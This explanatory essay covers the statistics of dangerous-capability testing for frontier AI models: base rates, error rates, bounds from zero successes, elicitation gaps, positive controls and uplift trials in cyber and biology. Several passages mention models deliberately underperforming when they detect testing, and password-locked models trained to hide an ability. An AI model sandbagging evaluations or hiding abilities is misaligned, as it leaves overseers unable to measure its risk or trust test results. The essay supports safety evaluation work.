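A lag like this can help someone estimate a base rate for an untested model. GPT-5.4 did not finish The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 did, and GLM-5.3 scores between them. Someone with no other information might give GLM-5.3 about a 50% chance of being able to finish it.

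Other evidence suggests that an even chance is too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. On short, separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, made the same comparison. On the ranges, which require a long chain of steps, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some of the index scores are based on only a few tests.

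AISI measured the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. In December it found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new ranges as the closed model from June. A prevalence measured in the spring among open models, whose safeguards users can remove, was therefore out of date by winter.

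The security company Irregular tests whether models can find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware, using challenges graded from Easy to Elite. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on Hard challenges of 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for Astra, but neither model solved an Elite challenge. A claim that a dangerous cyber capability is "rare" is therefore hard to interpret without a date, a group of models and a level of difficulty.

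### Whether a new model has a base rate at all

The speed of these changes gives force to a more basic objection, a version of what philosophers call the reference class problem. It can be set out in steps:

1. A base rate is a frequency, the share of the cases in a group that have some property.
2. That frequency is a guide to a new case only if the new case is like a random draw from the group.
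3. Frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, are too few to give a stable frequency.
4. They are not independent cases, because developers build each model with data, methods and code from earlier ones.
5. Developers intend each new model to be more capable than the last, so everyone knows beforehand that it differs from the group in the respect that matters.
6. So no frequency can serve as the base rate for a new frontier model, and the predictive value of its test result is undefined.

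Steps 3 to 5 are largely true. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, which is a lot for the field but still a small statistical sample. If 30 independent systems all lacked a capability, the true prevalence could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Related systems provide less information than independent ones, so the real uncertainty is greater. Step 5 matters most, because more data would not help. OpenAI saw no successes in four models, which did not predict GPT-5.5's result, and seeing none in forty weaker models would not have predicted it either.

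The usual reply is that step 1 is wrong, because the probability in Bayes' rule can be a degree of belief about this particular model rather than a frequency. That belief can be based on frequencies, but also on how close the model's predecessor came to having the capability, how much more training the new model had, and how fast such models have been improving.

Capability trends can provide an estimate of the base rate, though not always a stable one. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026.

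Suppose a developer's last model could manage one-hour tasks, the capability threshold corresponds to four-hour tasks, and the next model arrives 10 months later. The first estimate puts the new model at 2.4 hours, well short of the threshold, and the second puts it at 4.4 hours, just past it. A developer who relied on the trend would have put the probability of the new model reaching the threshold well below one half in November and above one half in February, without learning anything new about the model.

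We can still apply Bayes' rule if the base rate is a degree of belief, but we lose several advantages that a frequency would have provided.

People who disagree about a frequency can settle it by counting the cases again. When they hold different degrees of belief, both may be reasonable, and finding out who judges better requires scoring many of their forecasts, which takes a long time when there are few models to forecast. Experts can also be wrong together. After the Zero Energy result, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

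Having the developer write down the prior and the reasons for it before the test also protects against wishful thinking, because the result cannot then influence the prior. With the 90/90 test, a flag means a 69% probability of the capability if the prior is 20%, but only 16% if the prior is 2%. A company that wants to release a flagged model could therefore argue for the lower prior after seeing the result. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that setting a limit beforehand makes this harder.

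When the prior is a degree of belief, it is also easy to count the same evidence twice. A developer might raise its prior because a new model scored well on a cyber benchmark, then raise its estimate again because the same score triggered a flag. The prior should rest only on what the developer knew apart from the test.

Finally, the reply does not address the test's error rates. Measuring sensitivity requires several models known to have the capability, and when a capability has only just appeared, there may be one such model or none. The developer then has to guess the error rates as well as the prior.

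### From the share flagged to the true prevalence

The share of models that a test flags includes false alarms and leaves out misses, so counting flags across many models is not enough to measure prevalence and avoid the argument about priors. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they survey a population with an imperfect test. Their standard correction is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

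Let q be the share of models flagged and p, as before, the true prevalence. Adding the correct flags to the false alarms gives

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the share of models flagged minus the share that would be flagged if no model had the capability. The denominator is the chance of a flag for a capable model minus the chance for a model without the capability. If the test flags 18 of 100 models and has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the estimated prevalence is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. Using the 18% flag rate as the prevalence would overstate it by almost a factor of two.

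The correction works well when there are many cases and the error rates are known. With AI models neither condition usually holds. Here is the same result, 18 flags in 100 models, under other assumptions about the test:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 98% | 18% |
| **90%** | 90% | 10% |
| **50%** | 90% | 20% |
| **90%** | 82% | 0% |
| **90%** | 80% | −3% |

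If the specificity is really 82%, a group of 100 models, none of them capable, would produce 18 flags on average. The estimate in the last line is below zero, which is impossible and is a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong or that chance has distorted a small sample. Chance can shift the estimate a good deal even when the error rates are right. With 100 independent models and the 90/90 test, the 95% interval around the estimate of 10% runs from about 1% to 19%, and with ten models the estimate would be nearly worthless.

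The survey of biological tools rated 23% of a sample of 57 as Red. If the Red rating were a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the true prevalence in the sample would be 16%. If its specificity were 77%, the same ratings would be compatible with no dangerous tools at all. Nobody has measured the error rates, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which is right. Correcting for test errors would also not extend the result to the other 1,074 tools, because it would not correct for how the sample was chosen.

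### Giving results for several prevalences

Since no single prevalence is beyond dispute, a developer that publishes only one predictive value hides the assumption that matters most. It can instead publish the test's estimated error rates and show what the result would mean at several prevalences. For the 90/90 test, such a table might look like this:

| Probability before the test | After a flag | After a clear result |
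|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 32% | 0.6% |
| **20%** | 69% | 2.7% |
| **60%** | 93% | 14% |

The rows could stand for different reference classes. The lowest might suit a model well behind the frontier, and the highest a successor to a model that had almost reached the threshold. Readers can then find the row they think is closest to the truth and see how much changes if they are wrong. If the error rates are also uncertain, the developer should vary them too, because the table's results depend on the 90% figures.

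The table will often show that the dispute does not affect the decision. If a developer would investigate any model with more than a 10% probability of a dangerous capability, it should investigate after a flag in all three rows. After a clear result, it should investigate only in the last row, so the prior is worth arguing about only after a clear result. The developer can also calculate the prior at which its decision would change. With this test, a clear result leaves a probability above 10% only if the prior was above 50%. Judging whether a new model is more likely than not to have a capability is easier than defending an exact probability.

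## What a clean result shows, and how capable models are missed

The figures for a clear result in the last table assume that the test catches 90% of capable models. If it caught only half of them, a clear result would lower a 20% prior to 12% instead of 2.7%. Developers rarely know which figure is closer to the truth. They usually have only a record of the model failing every attempt at a dangerous task. The model may have failed because it lacks the ability, because it was unlucky, or because the test couldn't bring the ability out.

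### Why tests give a lower bound on ability

If a model breaks into a test network, it has shown that it can. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound.

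The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and a way of working. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. With a cutoff of 50%, a developer would have cleared the model under the first set-up and flagged it under the second.

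The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured ability and its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability is a claim about one testing set-up unless it specifies how the testers elicited the result.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4 Turbo, but the gap has not closed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied one cause of it for AISI. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may process in one attempt. The researchers raised these limits and let models submit answers repeatedly. These are the average gains from the larger budgets on four benchmarks:

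| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge)** | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| **FrontierMath (mathematics)** | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| **SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering)** | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| **HealthBench (medicine)** | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

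The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. For cybersecurity, AISI ran ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that generous limit was too low to measure their full ability.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a fixed budget can therefore miss more ability with each generation. If a developer keeps last year's test unchanged so that results stay comparable, the test may become less sensitive.

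Feedback also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. An attacker trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked, so a cyber test without feedback could understate the danger.

Better elicitation does not help if the testers never thought of the relevant task. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model trained partly on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that human experts would miss. A model may also deliberately underperform when it detects that it is being tested.

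How much the lower bound matters depends on the threat. To assess misuse, testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model that rarely refuses or the freedom to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose most of that advantage if the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. If the concern is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, eliciting more than attackers could is not enough, because the model might use abilities that no human has elicited.

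### From "did not show it" to "cannot do it"

A developer that clears a model because it failed the tests relies on several assumptions. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart identify three that developers often leave unstated. With those assumptions included, the argument runs:

1. The testers considered every way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. For each way, they chose a proxy task that any model able to cause the harm could also do.
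3. They elicited the model's full ability on each proxy task, or at least as much of it as an attacker could.
4. The model failed all the proxy tasks.
5. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but the test results support only the fourth.

The second premise requires tasks that a dangerous model could not fail. Developers often choose tasks that would be alarming if a model succeeded, such as finding an unknown flaw in a well-protected system. But a model that cannot find unknown flaws might still break into a company by using known flaws that the company has not repaired. Failing such a task can therefore be poor evidence of safety, even if succeeding would be good evidence of danger.

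Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these premises for misuse, given enough expert knowledge of how attackers work. For models acting on their own, they currently see no way to justify the second and third premises. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, which outside experts would review, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

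One objection is that this standard could halt almost any project. Someone can always imagine a better scaffold or an overlooked route to harm, so no developer can prove the first three premises. Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, though they do not ask for proof.

A clean result can still be useful when its premises are only probable. Suppose each of the first three premises has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. There is then a 73% chance that all three hold. If the test catches every capable model when they all hold and none otherwise, its sensitivity is 73%. If it also never flags a model without the capability, a clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by almost four. Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they deny that a failure to elicit a capability is,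 on its own, strong evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the testers would have succeeded with a capable model. Barnett and Thiergart's criticism of current practice is harder to answer, because developers seldom measure that success rate.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose that the first three premises hold, so that only chance could hide the capability. The model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, where p is the success rate of this one model and not the prevalence among models. If the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes in n attempts is

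(1 − p)ⁿ

An upper limit for p is the rate at which a clean sheet would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the exact limit as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05.

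| Attempts without a success | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 30% | 26% |
| **30** | 10% | 9.5% |
| **100** | 3% | 3.0% |
| **520** | 0.58% | 0.57% |
| **2,100** | 0.14% | 0.14% |

After ten failures in ten attempts, a developer cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model succeeds a quarter of the time. A model with a success rate above the 95% upper limit would fail all ten attempts less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, since that claim would require a prior.

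Because an attacker can try repeatedly, even a low upper limit on the success rate per attempt may be too high. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 1%, a developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

### Testing whether a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML workshop, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The developer first chooses the highest success rate it could accept, called p₀. The test assumes that the model's rate is at least p₀, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds too rarely for it to be plausible. The test is one-sided because the developer wants to know only whether the rate is below p₀.

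If p₀ is 1% and the accepted chance of error is 5%, the developer needs at least 299 attempts, all of them failures. A model with a rate of exactly 1% would fail all of 30 attempts 74% of the time, so 30 failures could not support the claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were similarly statistically underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them.

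In a test of 299 attempts, a model whose true rate is 0.1%, well below p₀, would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once and so not being cleared. Allowing one success would reduce this problem, but the developer would then need 473 attempts to keep the same 5% limit on wrongly clearing a model.

The sequential version saves attempts by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For example, a tester might compare a rate of 1% with a rate of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. If the ratio falls to 1/20, the tester concludes that the rate is below 1%. If it rises to 10, the tester stops without clearing the model. With these limits, the chance of clearing a model with a 1% rate is at most 5%, and the chance of not clearing one with a 0.1% rate is at most 10%.

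A model that never succeeds reaches 1/20 after 332 attempts, about 30% fewer than the 473 in the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. (They also give corrections for testing many capabilities at once.)

The method needs p₀ as a number, so whether a published result is underpowered can depend on how someone translates a threshold written in words into a success rate. The test also assumes that the attempts are independent.

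### How far a clean sheet should change a belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses likelihood ratios to calculate how much a clean result should change anyone's opinion, which an upper limit does not show. Kaur's "harm rate" is the share of test prompts that produce a harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to attempts at a dangerous task.

Suppose that a model's harm rate is either 0.1%, which is too high, or 0.05%, which is acceptable. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is

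[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ = 0.77

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a probability of 44% afterwards. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. A clean result is more informative about common harms because a model with a high rate of harm would probably have produced at least one harmful output during the test.

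The ratio also depends on which rate counts as acceptable. Comparing a 0.1% rate with a model that never produces the harm would give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77. How small the ratio needs to be depends partly on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Kaur also calculates the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful outputs at all, which Kaur calls false certification:

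| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **0.1%** | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **0.01%** | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| **0.001%** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. It would almost certainly detect a harm rate of 1% but would usually miss one of 0.01%. When the harm rate is ten times lower, a test needs about ten times as many prompts for the same chance of detection. Kaur therefore argues that such tests have some value but cannot rule out the rarest harms. The rates in the table are assumptions, and Kaur does not claim to know which of them applies to, say, biological weapons.

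A single harmful output can be weak evidence when comparing these harm rates. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the 0.5% rate. But one genuine success is enough to show that the model can produce the output at all.

### Attempts that fail together

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which the effective number of prompts is

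n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25, they provide about as much as 153, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.0% instead of the 0.6% it would give for 520 independent prompts. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and prefers a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

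It can be hard to tell what a developer counted. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a bad response, but not the share of responses that are bad. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results from several developers and finds similar differences in what they counted. One OpenAI figure counts repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic figure counts tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts each. The rule of three would give a bound per attempt for the first and per task for the second.

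Attempts are even easier to miscount in expert red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has made one attempt in Kaur's sense. A second attempt requires starting over, preferably with a different expert.

The worst kind of dependence comes from a fault that affects every attempt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the test set-up lacks something the model needs, so that every attempt fails. Otherwise, a capable model succeeds on 5% of attempts. The probability that a capable model produces a clean sheet is then

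0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ

The probability that a capable model fails every attempt can never fall below 20%, however many attempts are made. If the prior is 20% and models without the capability always fail, 100 failed attempts lower the probability of the capability to 4.9%, and 1,000 lower it only to 4.8%. A developer that assumed independence and ignored the possible fault in the set-up would have calculated 0.15% after the first 100. After those 100 attempts, checking the set-up is far more useful than making more attempts.

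Sequential tests have the same weakness, although they need slightly less than independence. *agent-risk* (2026) proves that a similar test's limit on wrong clearances holds as long as every attempt has at least the threshold chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Only the test's guarantees about power and cost depend on independence. A faulty set-up breaks even the weaker condition, because after 300 failures something is probably wrong with the test, so the next attempt is much less likely than usual to succeed.

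Dependence also matters when testers break a long task into stages. Complete successes at such tasks may be too rare to count, so testers start the model at each milestone to see whether it can reach the next. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models on a task with four milestones, and both failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. From this result, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, it could make at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

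The difference arises because an agent that has to start again after each failure needs four successes in a row. If p is the chance of passing each milestone and B is the number of attempts, its chance of finishing is roughly B × p⁴ when p is small. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so its chance is roughly (B × p)⁴/24, which rises much faster with B. After the same clean result, an attacker who can save work between attempts is therefore far more dangerous than one who cannot.

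Both results assume that an agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose a hidden factor lets an agent pass both milestones of a two-stage task 10% of the time, and otherwise it passes neither. Testing each milestone separately would give a 10% success rate for each, and multiplying these rates would give a 1% chance of finishing in two attempts, although the true chance is 10%.

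*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses intermediate levels to estimate the probability of rare outputs, instead of waiting for the outputs to appear. This can save many attempts, but the estimate is only as accurate as the conditional probabilities used to calculate it.

### Positive controls

A developer can check a test for faults by running it on a model known to have the capability. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control. If the test fails to flag the control, a clean result for a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks the capability.

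Kaur uses controls to measure how well a test separates capable models from the rest. Let q₁ be the chance that one full run of the test elicits the dangerous behaviour from a capable model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of n independent clean runs is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, one clean run gives a ratio of one ninth, the same as a clear result from the 90/90 test. With AdvBench-style prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean responses to get equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. If q₀ were 85%, even with q₁ still at 90%, five clean runs would give a ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than the single run above, because the test would succeed almost as often against other models as against capable ones.

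Finding a suitable control can be difficult. One option is to use an older model that has already shown the capability under a more thorough test. A developer with a quick cyber test, for example, could run it on models that have taken over networks in AISI's tests. Another option is to build a model with a known hidden ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments where researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability without the password. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could tell whether the elicitation had worked.

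Evidence other than the test being checked must show that the control is capable. If developers chose their controls because the test had flagged them, its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Having few controls also leaves the sensitivity uncertain. A test that flagged ten out of ten independent capable models could still miss up to 26% of such models, according to the exact formula for zero events.

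A control can also be easier to elicit than the new model. Its abilities may depend on familiar tools, or it may cooperate where the new model would underperform. The measured q₁ would then be too high for the new model. A control can still expose a missing tool or an inadequate token limit, which repeated attempts on the new model could not reveal. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

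### When tests thin out near the threshold

So far we have assumed that a test has a single probability of detecting a capable model. In practice, developers may have many good tests for moderate abilities and few for the most dangerous ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem.

They place every ability on a single scale of danger, y. Each model has a true level on that scale, and the developer's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The test sensitivity function, r(y), describes how densely the tests cover each level. It is the rate, per unit of danger, at which the tests detect that a model can reach level y, ignoring any tests for higher levels. Because r(y) is a rate, it can exceed 1, unlike sensitivity measured as the share of capable models detected.

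To get the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold y*, divide the range between y* and the model's true level into thin slices. In a slice of width du, the tests have a chance of r(u) × du of detecting the model. The developer misses the crossing only if the tests in every slice miss it. Multiplying those chances together gives

probability of detection = 1 − exp(−A)

where A is the area under r(u) between the threshold and the model's true level. Tests below the threshold do not contribute to A, because a success on them does not show that the model has crossed it.

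Suppose the threshold is 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. In one case, r is 2 at every level. In the other, r is 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, because the developer ran out of time to build harder tests. The threshold is invented, but the rates match those in Bova and colleagues' illustrations.

| Model's true level | Detection if r stays at 2 | Detection if r falls to 0.1 at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
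| **7** | 63% | 5% |
| **8** | 95% | 14% |
| **10** | 99.9% | 30% |

At level 8, A is 1.5 × 2 = 3 in the first case and 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 in the second. Thinning that starts only half a unit below the threshold therefore changes detection from nearly certain to unlikely.

The developer might not notice the problem from its results. In the second case, a model at level 8 has an 82% chance of showing nothing above level 6, and its highest detected level would then average about 5.5. A model whose true level is 6 would produce the same average, so both models would appear safely below the threshold even though one had crossed it.

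Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause this kind of thinning, because hurried companies have less time to build tests for more dangerous abilities. The findings on token limits suggest that thinning can also happen when the tests stay the same. If newer models need larger token budgets to solve the hardest tasks, a fixed budget lowers r at the top of the scale.

The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that one scale can represent every kind of danger. Bova and colleagues concede that its strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They did not estimate r for any real set of tests, because published results do not provide enough information. The formula also treats a miss at one level as independent of misses at other levels. If there were a 20% chance that a fault in the set-up stopped every test from working, the 95% chance of detecting an AI model at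 level 8 would fall to 76%, and adding more tests with the same fault could never raise it above 80%.

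## What makes a flag a false alarm, and how anyone could tell

Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise false alarms. Real tests do, but counting them requires deciding what a false alarm is, and people who dismiss a flag can mean different things. Suppose a developer flags a model because it did well on a test of virology questions:

| Reason to call the flag false | What it means for this model | What would reveal it |
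|---|---|---|
| **The score overstates the ability** | The model saw the answers in training | New questions on the same topics |
| **The ability is below the capability threshold** | The model can answer virologists' questions but cannot get a novice through the work | A trial in which novices do the work |
| **The model adds no danger** | Novices succeed with the model, but just as many succeed without it | The same trial, with a comparison group that lacks the model |

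An overstated score produces a false alarm, in the sense used so far, only if the model's true ability is below the threshold. A model that has memorised the answers may still be dangerous.

Whether flagging a model that adds no danger counts as a false alarm depends on how the developer words its threshold. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. By that standard, a flag can be correct even if many other models already offer the same help, although restricting one more model might then prevent little harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the model with whatever conventional tools people have now. It divides people's performance with the model by their performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift.

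An existing AI model can also serve as the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam, the company's new model, or the existing Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A small difference between two models cannot support that conclusion on its own, because both might help a great deal.

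The share of a test's flags that are correct can depend heavily on what a flag is taken to mean. Suppose a test flags 20 models. Four have overstated scores and little real ability, nine have real ability below the threshold, three are above the threshold but add no danger, and four are above it and add danger. Then 80% of the flags are correct if a flag means real ability, 35% if it means ability above the threshold, and 20% if it means added danger.

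How much danger a model adds also depends on who uses it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that states may gain relatively less than other users because they are already so capable, but that even a modest gain by a state could matter more. The same flag could therefore be a false alarm for lone novices and correct for a well-equipped group.

### Why a pass proves less than a failure

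A model that cannot answer virology questions probably cannot guide a novice through virology, but one that can answer them may still be a poor guide. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the large laboratory trial described below, explained in a post for METR (2026) that companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger when models still did worse than experts on them. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Models now beat experts on most such benchmarks, and Righetti considers benchmarks alone insufficient for judging the risk.

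A failure on such a test is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose that 95% of the leading models that could guide a novice pass the virology questions, as do 60% of those that could not. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or 1.6, and a failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. If the prior probability that a model could guide a novice is 20%, a pass raises it to 28% and a failure lowers it to 3%.

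Both results of such a test are informative. If a failure lowers the probability, a pass must raise it, because the probabilities after each result, weighted by how often that result occurs, average to the prior. The rise is small here because most models pass.

A failure becomes less reassuring as models improve. If 90% of the incapable models pass instead of 60%, a pass leaves the probability that a model is capable at 21%, and a failure lowers it only to 11%. Hardly any model fails by then, so the developer rarely gets even that reassurance.

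Developers can respond with harder tests, but each is open to a similar objection. A model that knows the facts may be unable to adapt a laboratory protocol, and one that can diagnose an expert's problem may be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. A much more demanding trial would give novices $50,000 each, a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage, and three months to make a relatively harmless virus. They would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the techniques themselves. Half would have AI to help them, and half would have only the internet.

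A positive result in such a trial would be more informative than a null result. Suppose the trial detects uplift from 70% of capable models and 5% of the others. A positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of 14, and would raise the probability that the model is capable from the 28% left by the virology questions to 85%. A null result would lower it from 28% to 11%.

Even this trial is open to objections. If both groups did well, the danger would be real, but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it. There is also no agreement on what success rate among novices should cause alarm, whether 5% or 50%. Complete beginners may be the wrong people to test, since many people have laboratory experience and an attacker could pay one of them to teach the basics. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak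 defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, it said it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had been in the same position with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it added safeguards without being sure the model had reached the threshold.

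Ho and Berg (2025) examined that decision and the biology tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI. They found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models scored close to the maximum on most of the public benchmarks. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which is hard enough that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Ho and Berg considered low benchmark scores a good sign of safety and high scores "highly ambiguous".

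They found it nearly impossible to judge most of the other tests, because developers published so little about them. In its uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. People with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not explain whether scores could exceed 100%.

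Sceptics about AI and bioweapons usually point to hands-on skill and laboratory access as obstacles, and the developers' tests barely measured either. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

### Uplift in written and computer-based work

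The largest trial of attack planning shows how much the conclusion about one model can depend on which of two reasonable criteria is used. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, run for Amazon, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans using either a model not yet released or only the internet. Some first planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

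One criterion, expert-level instruction, was met if experts gave that rating in at least 10% of cases. The stricter criterion, material uplift, required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale for both new and revised plans.

| Area | Rated expert-level | Meets the 10% criterion | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical** | 69% | Yes | No |
| **Biological** | 19% | Yes | No |
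| **Radiological** | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| **Nuclear** | 26% | Yes | No |

If material uplift is the standard for a correct flag, three of the four flags for expert-level instruction were false alarms. But the uplift criterion could have missed real effects. Gupta and colleagues required improvement in both kinds of plan and applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons, a type of correction that Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. Nobody carried out the plans, so even the radiological result depends on experts' opinions about what would have worked.

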